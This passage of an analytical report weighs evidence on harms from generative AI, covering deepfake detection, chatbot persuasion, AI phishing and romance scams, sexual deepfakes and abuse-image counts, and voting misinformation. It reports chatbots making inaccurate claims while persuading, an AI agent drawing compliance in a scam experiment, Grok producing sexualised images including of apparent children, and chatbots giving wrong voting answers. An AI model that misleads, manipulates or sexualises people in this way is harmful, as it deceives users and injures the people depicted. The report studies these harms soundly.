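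Other recent studies found similar overall results. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made by AI, and the participants classified 62.5 percent correctly. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 participants averaged 60 percent. They recognised 79 percent of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those generated from a text description. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants recognised 72 percent of the deepfakes. A single figure for how well people detect fakes is therefore not very informative unless readers also know how the videos were made and what they show.

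Before they started, participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted on average that they would get 62 percent of their answers right, which was almost exactly correct. However, they tended to overrate themselves compared with other people. Participants who were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the videos and more inclined to think that a person had made them. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident.

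All these participants knew to look for fakes, whereas people scrolling through a feed usually aren't looking for them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched one deepfake and four genuine videos without a warning were no more likely to notice something odd than people who watched only genuine videos. Detection tests probably exaggerate how often people spot a fake unprompted. But test clips also lack the poster's name, comments from other viewers and fact-checks, any of which might help people spot a fake.

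The results for voices are more worrying because a phone call offers fewer clues. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports a similar bias towards calling clones human. The 80 percent figure is more relevant to family emergency scams, because a parent on the phone is judging whether the voice is their child's rather than whether it is AI-generated. Parents may know their child's voice better than participants know a stranger's, but fear and a bad line would make the task harder.

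### Written propaganda

In an experiment published in PNAS Nexus in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave 8,221 Americans articles on subjects that real covert propaganda campaigns had used, such as the war in Syria. Among people who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the propagandists' claim. Agreement was 47.4 percent among people who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent among those who read articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The AI text was about as persuasive as the original when a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles.

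The articles changed many answers, but AI did not make them more persuasive. Its advantage was lower cost, as it was for the Russian-backed site DCWeekly. The participants knew little about many of the claims, so they had few reasons to resist them. Goldstein and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence about subjects on which people have held opinions for years.

### Conversation

Conversations with a language model persuade people more than a written message from the same model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Some participants only read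 a 200-word message by one of two OpenAI models, which moved their opinions by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved opinions by about 10.

The researchers also tested what made a chatbot persuasive. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, with a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. Giving it information about the individual added less than half a point on average. So far, the evidence on tailored messages favours the sceptics.

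The settings that made chatbots most persuasive also tended to make their claims least accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. But falsehoods don't seem to persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. It is more likely that when a model is pushed to produce many claims, a larger share of them are inaccurate.

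In a study published in Nature on the same day, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. Shortly before the 2024 election, they asked 2,306 Americans whom they preferred, then randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

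Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare this 3.9-point shift with political advertising, which they say moves vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots are probably more persuasive, but the 3.9 points measure a change in support for a candidate, not in vote choices. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump, so the shift doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of voters changed sides.

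*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a test with real money, AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

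AI seems to have won by giving more information. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The advantage may therefore be smaller in a spoken debate, where listeners can't take in 300 words at once. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

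These effects fade. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after a month, and 36 to 42 percent remained in the 2025 British experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the 2026 study again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations held just before a vote.

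### Phishing and scams

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent each of 101 people from universities one of four kinds of email (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). The share who clicked on a link was 12 percent for a generic scam email, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails by a fully automated AI system, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked. The journal version (*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, 2026) reports on the same 101 people, so it isn't a replication.

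This is good evidence that AI phishing works much better than a generic scam, but weak evidence that it works as well as expert phishing. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison was also unequal, because the AI system researched each target and wrote a personal email, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Experts who had spent an hour on each target might have done better. Participants had also agreed to receive marketing emails, which may have made them more willing to click.

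A larger test supports the main result. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that sent roughly 9,000 university employees emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals, and sometimes better. In 2025, Heiding and Reuters sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older American volunteers (Carrier Management, 2025). About 11 percent clicked (Digital Watch, *Generative AI enables rapid phishing attacks on older users*). Neither report mentions a comparison with human-written emails, so the 11 percent figure doesn't show whether using AI made the emails more effective.

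If AI only matches a skilled writer, criminals benefit mainly from its lower cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when a criminal has many targets. That fits the 2018 prediction that cheap tailored attacks would make ordinary people worth targeting.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied the slower scams run by the compounds in Southeast Asia. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a person and an AI agent, believing both were human. When each partner finally made a request, about ten participants (46 percent) complied with the AI's and about four (18 percent) with the person's. Participants also reported more trust in the AI. The sample is tiny, and the human operators may have been less practised than real scammers.

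Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims, and found that language models were already widely used there. These interviews are stronger evidence of use than complaints to the FBI, because the workers know what software they used. In one division of a scam compound, 87 percent of the workers made first contact or built trust, the tasks the AI agent performed in the experiment.

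### From a paid experiment to a feed

A paid participant has to read the message or watch the video. In a feed, most people never see a given post, and many who do scroll past it in a second. An experiment measures the effect on people who pay attention, so estimating the effect on a whole population requires two more numbers:

average effect = effect on people who attend × share of the population exposed × share of those exposed who attend

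The table applies this to effects from the two studies that Hackenburg led. The shares are invented.

| Case | Effect on people who attend | Share exposed | Share who attend | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written post in a feed | 7 points | 20% | 5% | 0.07 points |
| Campaign chatbot, just before the vote | 12.9 points | 5% | 10% | 0.06 points |
| The same chatbot, five to ten months earlier | 1.9 points | 5% | 10% | 0.01 points |
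| Slanted answers from a chatbot that many voters already consult | 12.9 points | 50% | 40% | 2.6 points |

The campaign chatbot is nearly twice as persuasive as the post, but its average effect is slightly smaller because so few people talk to it. No poll could detect a change of 0.06 points. The slanted popular chatbot would have a far larger effect, which suggests that the companies with the most users have more potential influence than any covert campaign, though the table doesn't show that they use that influence.

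The calculation assumes that people who choose to talk to a political chatbot would respond like paid participants. They may already be supporters, which leaves less room to persuade them, and they will also hear from the other side. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the measured effects probably understate the real ones, since exposure in real life is continuous and builds up. Repetition could offset some of the fading of these effects. But the 2026 study's participants talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot every month.

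AI text persuades people who read it, but most of the mass-produced posts from covert campaigns had hardly any readers. This explains most of the apparent conflict between these experiments and the incident record. The experiments weaken the sceptical claim that better content would barely matter even if it reached people, but they don't weaken the sceptics' argument about distribution.

More than half of the participants clicked on an AI-written phishing email, yet reported losses from business email compromise have hardly grown. This gap needs another explanation, because phishing emails do reach people. Clicking on an email doesn't transfer money, and a company may require a second person to approve a transfer. Criminals who already wrote good emails would also gain little from a tool that writes equally good ones. Defenders can use AI too. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, the model Claude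 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so a false alarm rate of 10 percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

The incident record may also omit some cases of persuasion, because outsiders can't count private conversations. If campaigns or scammers move from fakes to private conversations, the number of reported incidents could fall while the harm grows.

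### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron predicted that deepfakes would help people dismiss genuine evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others read an apology or were given no response.

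The false denials raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. They worked better than an apology or silence, and Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* also reports this. The denials worked against written reports but largely failed against video. In a further experiment, a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain in support.

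So the benefit of lying is real, but it doesn't depend on deepfakes. Politicians could deny newspaper reports long before AI. Chesney and Citron's new idea was that people would also be able to deny recordings, but in these experiments denial worked worst against recordings. The result may not last, because Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before anybody could make realistic video from a written description. Viewers who know how easy such video now is to make may accept a denial more readily.

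Politicians have tried to dismiss evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a genuine photograph of a Harris rally. In September 2025 he said that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI, although his press office had already treated it as real. He also joked that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. These cases show that people use the excuse, but not how many voters believe it.

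Disbelief in genuine video was also common before the current tools. In Barari and colleagues' 2020 experiment, half of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats believed a genuine recording of Obama suggesting to Russia's president that he would have more flexibility after his election. 81 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats believed a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19. A new test with the same clips could show whether people have become more sceptical or continue to reject what doesn't suit them.

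### Trust in news and elections

Trust in news has not fallen sharply since generative AI became popular in late 2022, although predictions of an "infocalypse" implied that it would. The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people in several dozen countries every year whether they trust most news most of the time. On average, 44 percent did in 2018, 42 percent in early 2022, and 40 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. The list of countries has changed a little, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

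Americans' trust in the news has fallen further. The share telling the polling company Gallup that they have at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly was 45 percent in 2018, 34 percent in 2022 and 28 percent in 2025. The decline is serious, but it slowed from an average of nearly 3 points a year before 2022 to 2 points a year afterwards. If AI sped up the decline, other factors must have slowed it by at least as much.

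Trust in elections has risen, contrary to the forecasts. After the 2020 election, 59 percent of American voters told the Pew Research Center that elections across the country had been run well, compared with 88 percent after the 2024 election. Among Trump's voters the share rose from 21 to 93 percent, while among the Democratic candidate's voters it fell from 94 to 84 percent. This trust depends so heavily on who won that a national average could easily hide an effect of AI.

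These surveys can rule out a sudden, general collapse in trust, but not a slower loss of trust in particular kinds of evidence. Someone might trust a newspaper as much as before but no longer believe any video from a stranger, which could be a sensible response to better fakes.

Worry about AI is much more common than any measured change in belief. In September 2024, 57 percent of Americans told Pew that they were very or extremely concerned about people using AI to spread misleading information about election candidates. Their answers reflect what they expect to happen to voters in general, not whether they have seen or believed a deepfake. News coverage alone could produce this concern.

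### Whether warnings lower trust

Warnings about deepfakes could make people distrust genuine video. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants saw a genuine recording of the actor who played the corrupt official. Those given no warning rated his guilt at 2.18 on average. A general warning that deepfakes exist, with no mention of that video, lowered the average to 1.49. Each group had only about 40 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

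The same reminder made people more cautious about what they saw, but no more likely to identify the fake version as a deepfake. A correct warning about a specific video is more useful. In an experiment with about 1,000 participants, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that such a warning made a deepfake seem more fake and less reliable.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, the researchers told some participants that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent of them selected the deepfake and no other video, close to the 20 percent expected from choosing one video at random. The rate was low partly because nearly half selected more than one video. Among the other half or so, who selected just one, roughly two in five were right. The warning helped some participants identify the deepfake but made others suspicious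 of genuine videos too.

The harm done by general suspicion depends on how common fakes are. If viewers performed as they did in Shykula and colleagues' test and 10 of 1,000 videos were fake, they would correctly suspect about 5 fakes and wrongly suspect about 238 genuine videos. If half of the videos were fake, they would correctly suspect 263 and wrongly suspect 120. General warnings will therefore become more accurate as AI videos become more common, although many of those videos will be harmless entertainment.

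## Harms the forecasts gave little weight

By 2019, fake sexual images were the most common measured use of deepfakes, but the best-known forecasts concentrated on elections, propaganda and fraud. Unlike a political deepfake, which has to convince somebody before it can change a vote, a fake sexual image can harm the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### The 2019 count

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Amsterdam deepfake-detection company Deeptrace, found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018. About 96 percent were pornographic. On the five pornography sites the researchers examined most closely, all the people shown were women, and 99 percent worked in entertainment. Politicians made up 12 percent of the people in the YouTube deepfakes they examined.

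Ajder and colleagues classed 96 percent of the deepfake videos they found as pornographic. Of the videos they found, 13,254 were on nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography. Such sites label their videos as deepfakes, but people who post political fakes to deceive others do not, so political fakes may have been harder to find. Even if the count had missed 1,000 of them, though, the pornographic share would still have been about 90 percent.

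The count is a poor guide to the harm done to people who weren't famous. It covers only videos on public sites, while a fake of a student or colleague is more likely to be a still image in a private chat. There were already signs of demand for such images. In June 2019 an app for making fake nude images of women had 95,464 active users, according to its creators, who withdrew it within days of its launch. A journalist's criticism of the app probably brought in most of those users within 24 hours.

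### Who foresaw it

Many people knew about the harm from pornographic deepfakes early. In December 2017, Vice journalist Samantha Cole reported on the first deepfakes, which were pornographic. Chesney and Citron discussed sexual exploitation in 2018 and expected most victims to be women. In 2019, Henry Ajder complained that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" (Tech Times, 2019). Cox, also at Vice, wrote that political actors might adopt deepfakes later, but that people were already using them to harass women. California passed laws on both political and pornographic deepfakes in autumn 2019.

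The main forecasts gave much less space to sexual images than to other harms. The cocktail bet and the best-known Metaculus questions were about politicians. Caldwell and colleagues' list of 20 AI crimes had no separate entry for sexual images, and the World Economic Forum's survey ranked misinformation first. OpenAI's list of misuses for GPT-2 also omitted sexual images, understandably, because GPT-2 could only write text. Even Deeptrace's report, which found that nearly all deepfakes were pornographic, spent three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity.

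Forecasters therefore mostly left this harm off their lists rather than ranking it low. The omission is hard to defend by saying the harm already existed, because forecasters still needed to predict how large it would become. Deeptrace expected it to grow "unless decisive action is taken", but gave no number.

The claim that people knew early is also truer for some victims than for others. The women in the 2019 count were mostly actresses and singers. People said much less about schoolchildren making such images of one another, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, began monitoring AI-made material only in early 2023.

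### What the hotlines count

The IWF confirmed 4,586 realistic AI-made images of child sexual abuse in 2025. That was 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. It also found 3,440 AI-made videos, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports a rise of 26,362 percent, which is so large mainly because there were so few videos in 2024.

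The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, only 14 percent more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The 2024 total was therefore about 7,000, nearly all still images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be almost three times the 2025 total but less than twice the 2024 total. The increase looks real, but comparing it with 2025, a low year, makes it look steeper.

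The number of images doesn't show how many children are depicted, because one offender may make many images of the same child. IWF analysts may also miss more AI images as the tools improve. They used to recognise many by their polished look, but found in 2025 that this no longer worked, so they may now be recording some as photographs.

The American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. US law requires technology companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline hotline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The table shows what the 2025 figure includes.

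| Reports linked to generative AI, 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's detections in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' detections in training data | 12,000 |
| Users possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse material | 182,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 200,000 |

Amazon had scanned data intended for training AI models and reported suspected abuse material in it. These reports don't mean that anyone used AI to make an image, and according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* they contained no usable information about offenders or victims. NCMEC later revised the 2025 figure on its generative AI page to "more than 400,000", which excludes Amazon's reports.

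The 182,000 reports also cover different kinds of offence. Only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made material, and 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it. In the other 145,000, people used AI on existing abuse files without a written prompt, which did not necessarily produce a new image. These are still serious offences, but the 1.5 million figure is not a count of new abuse images.

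The larger numbers spread quickly. *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, an Associated Press article published by PBS, cited an increase from 4,700 reports in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025. Readers would naturally have connected that increase with schools, although Amazon's training data accounted for most of the 2025 reports.

Changes in the law can have a similar effect. Since 2024 the REPORT Act has required companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children as well. In 2025 reports of enticement rose 158 percent and reports of trafficking rose 323 percent, and NCMEC says the law affected both figures. Totals can also fall for technical reasons. The total number of CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral material,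 as the campaign group Fight the New Drug notes.

Some flaws in the reporting hide AI cases. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made. Companies had marked only about 11,000 that way, although the reporting form had included an option for this since October 2023. The strongest evidence of harm is the more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse material known to NCMEC. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

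Children also report images directly to Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. In 2025, 397 reports included images the child believed were fake, followed by 420 in the first half of 2026 (IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026)). The service only introduced the option to mark an image as fake in 2025, so part of the increase may come from children learning that they can do this. The child could also be wrong, or somebody could have faked the image with ordinary editing software rather than AI. However, each report comes from a child worried enough to ask for help, which no automated scan can establish.

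### What young people report

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline, but their results differ. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found that 1 in 17 young people had been the target of a deepfake nude (Education Week (2025)). A study across 11 countries by UNICEF, the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and INTERPOL found that as many as 1 in 25 children in some countries had been targeted in the previous year alone. The researchers put the total at 1.2 million or more children, a figure they must have extrapolated from their samples.

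Steel (2026) reports a much higher figure in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*. Of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, 36 percent said that somebody had made such an image of them without their consent. This is hard to accept as a national rate, because only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part, and families with some experience of the problem may have been more willing. Steel also excluded 264 participants, more than a quarter of those who started, because they gave an age outside the range. That is a lot for a panel recruited through parents, and it suggests that some people answered carelessly.

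In a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a US nonprofit, 40 percent of 1,316 students knew of a deepfake, harmless or not, of somebody connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. Fifteen percent knew of a sexual one, according to Elizabeth Laird of the centre in Marketplace's *Illicit sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024). *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites an English survey in which 13 percent of teenagers had experience of nude deepfakes, and a Spanish one in which a fifth of young people said that somebody had made AI nudes of them before they turned 18.

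| Survey | Who experienced or knew of it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | Children targeted in the past year, in the worst-affected countries | 4% |
| Thorn | US young people ever targeted | 6% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | US students who had heard of a case at school | 15% |
| Spanish survey | Young people targeted before they turned 18 | 20% |
| Steel | US teenagers ever targeted | 36% |

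The 15 percent figure can't be compared with the other figures, because many students may hear about the same incident. If a school of 1,000 students has one victim and 150 students hear about it, 15 percent know of a case but only 0.1 percent are victims.

The scoping review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* found little research on how common sexual deepfakes are. It also found that existing studies often combine them with other abuse involving sexual images, which makes it difficult to estimate how much harm deepfakes add. In Laird's survey, 39 percent of students had heard of non-consensual sexual images, real or fake, connected with their school, so genuine images remained a large part of the problem. AI probably adds victims more than it replaces older abuse, because it can be used against people who never took an intimate photograph.

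The surveys don't support a precise rate. Thorn's 6 percent is a plausible estimate for the United States, and even a rate of 2 percent would mean an average of one victim for every two classes of 25.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

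The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it about 20 percent too high or too low. The group did not establish how many images started from photographs of real people, so 3 million is not a count of victims. Still, 23,000 is five times the number of AI-made still images that the IWF confirmed in all of 2025. Part of the gap may arise because the IWF counts only images that are illegal in Britain, and many of Grok's may not meet that threshold. A hotline may also find only a small share of the total.

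X restricted image generation in replies so that only paying subscribers could use it on January 9, 2026, and announced on January 14 that it would stop Grok from making such edits to photographs of real people. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, California's attorney general on January 14, and the European Commission on January 26. Britain also moved to ban tools built to make fake nudes.

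Governments reacted within weeks, much faster than they had to the 2019 count, but users had already made a huge number of images. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution limits misinformation, but it did little to limit these images because the company whose tool generated them also owned the network on which they appeared.

### Wrong answers about voting

In most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues examined, the people harmed were not using the system. Chatbots that give voters wrong information are an exception, because they harm their own users. This problem was also known before the 2024 election. Early that year, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, asked election officials and other experts to rate answers from five models. The raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate.

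Two audits in 2026 found better but differing results. Testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics, and 14 percent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026). Kevin Greene of Princeton asked chatbots about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting, and 92 to 95 percent of the answers were accurate (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026).

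The difference is partly due to the questions. Eligibility rules change less often than deadlines and polling places, so they are probably easier for a model to get right. *Innovating for the Public Good* also counted outdated answers as failures, and some of those may have been harmless.

The choice of chatbots could explain most of the rest. The error rate in the first audit was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot received the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent, which is within Greene's range. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit reported similar results on the web.

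In a Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite, only 8 percent of US adults, or around 20 million people, had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If a quarter of them asked one question about how to vote, an error rate of 14 percent would produce about 700,000 wrong answers, and a rate of 6 percent about 300,000. Many of the people who got wrong answers would have checked elsewhere or voted anyway. The marginal harm also depends on how often they would have found wrong information without a chatbot, which neither audit measured.

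Chatbots did better with election conspiracy theories, the kind of falsehood that worried forecasters most. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots and found that they were good at rejecting these theories.

### Why private individuals were easier to harm

A deepfake can decide an election only if every step from capability to harm succeeds, and most of those steps are likely to fail. A sexual deepfake of a private person faces far fewer obstacles. Its maker needs no political aim or budget and may act out of a grudge or as a joke, and an audience of thirty classmates is enough to cause harm. The image doesn't have to be convincing, because the victim may be humiliated whether or not viewers believe it. Steel cites research in which victims feared being recognised in public and withdrew from social media.

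For a large school over one year, the probabilities might be 1 for the tool being available, 0.3 for a student using it this way, 0.8 for the image reaching other students and 0.9 for serious distress. Their product is about 0.22, compared with 0.009 in the earlier example of a deepfake deciding an election. These figures are also invented, but the school result would still be higher if they changed a lot, and there are far more schools than national elections.

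The defences are weaker too. Unlike a candidate, a 14-year-old has no press office and no journalists who will check a suspicious video for free, and a fact-check would make more people aware that the image exists.

A chatbot can give a voter wrong information without anyone misusing it, because the voter asks the question and reads the answer. A wrong answer can easily cause one person to lose their vote, but it is much less likely to change a result, since random errors would affect supporters of every party. The errors may not be entirely random, though. In Greene's audit, the chatbots were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so the lost votes in a close local race could come disproportionately from Spanish speakers.

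## Which forecasting errors recur

Most of the failed forecasts went wrong in one of ten ways. Seven of these errors were typical of alarmed forecasters, and three were typical of sceptics. The alarmed forecasters made far more predictions, though, so the count doesn't show which side was more accurate. Several forecasters made one error and avoided another, sometimes in the same paper.

### Errors of the alarmed

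The most common mistake was to infer that people would do something harmful on a large scale because a model could do it. OpenAI based its 2019 list of misuses for GPT-2 on what the model could write. In 2023, others predicted a flood of misinformation because outsiders could run Meta's LLaMA. Tim Hwang avoided this error in 2020 by asking what a deepfake would cost a propagandist and what cheaper methods would do the same job. In OpenAI's defence, a company has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it, so it has little evidence beyond what the model can do.

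Other forecasters considered how much false content people could produce, but not who would see it or want it. Brundage and colleagues imagined so many bot-written posts that accurate information would be hard to find, and Ovadya expected lies to overwhelm the marketplace of ideas. Simon, Altay and Mercier avoided this error in 2023 by making demand central to their argument. In their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay add that extra misinformation matters only if existing falsehoods leave some demand unmet. But forecasters writing in early 2018 had good reason to think false content could easily reach many people. A few months earlier, Facebook had told Congress that as many as 126 million Americans might have seen posts from Russian operators.

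That episode also helps explain why so many forecasters expected foreign and covert actors. Buchanan and colleagues asked in 2021 what foreign governments could do with GPT-3, and Chesney and Citron's example of a near miss was a Russian operation. The Manifold traders who asked whether one American party would use a fake recording against the other were closer to what happened in 2026. Sponsors aligned with one of the two main parties account for 91 percent of the AI-made advertisements in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026).

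The evidence for 2024 is less clear. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a research body based in Switzerland, collected 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), attributes 25 percent of the incidents to candidates and parties and 20 percent to foreign actors, while 46 percent had no known source. The foreign share could therefore be anything from 20 to 66 percent. Forecasters who worried about covert actors can fairly argue that such actors are the hardest to identify.

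Some forecasts set the date too early. In 2018 Andrew Grotto expected very convincing fake video within a year or two. In October 2023 Nancy Gibbs, who directed Harvard's Shorenstein Center, said that people would look back on 2024 as the first AI election, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). The Metaculus volunteers who gave a major political deepfake a 20 percent chance in 2018 did better. Gibbs was early by only one election cycle if judged by how much campaigns used AI, since spending on AI-made advertisements soared in 2026, as Deck reported. An error of two years matters less to legislators, who may need that long to pass a law, than to voters who heard in 2024 that they could no longer trust any video.

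Many warnings sounded more precise than they were because they gave figures without a denominator. Deloitte and the World Economic Forum cited very large percentage rises in deepfake cases without giving the starting number. Deloitte's later forecast about push payment fraud was better because it compared total losses in a baseline scenario with losses if AI-driven fraud grew faster. When fact-checkers published a total, AI's share was usually small. Simon and Altay report that Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, found AI misinformation in about 23 of its 1,695 fact-checks (1.35 percent).

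Reports of a harm can also increase because people are paying more attention to it. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) cites a Financial Times analysis of Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. Mentions of deepfakes in the notes followed the release of new image generators more closely than major elections. Still, when a harm is new, there is no total to compare the reports with. Anyone who had waited for the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints, published in its report on 2025, would have said nothing about voice cloning for years.

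Forecasters also focused on spectacular harms over common ones. The 2018 cocktail bet was about a political video, and Caldwell and colleagues left sexual images off their list of 20 crimes. In a 2024 article about elections, the Munich Security Conference put non-consensual sexual images and videos of women at an estimated 90 percent of all deepfakes, but mentioned them as an example of disinformation. Chesney and Citron largely avoided this error by discussing sexual exploitation alongside politics. A fake that started a war would do more damage than thousands of school cases, so even a small chance of one could justify putting it first. This argument is reasonable, but it requires an estimate of that chance, which hardly any forecasters gave.

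Finally, many warnings were worded so that no outcome could refute them. Chesney and Citron's forecast about elections and Europol's about synthetic content had this fault, but Scott Alexander's numbered predictions did not. A wide range would also have been honest, and could have been checked later, even for the many experts who would say that they had no basis for a number and that a made-up one would mislead people.

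### Errors of the sceptics

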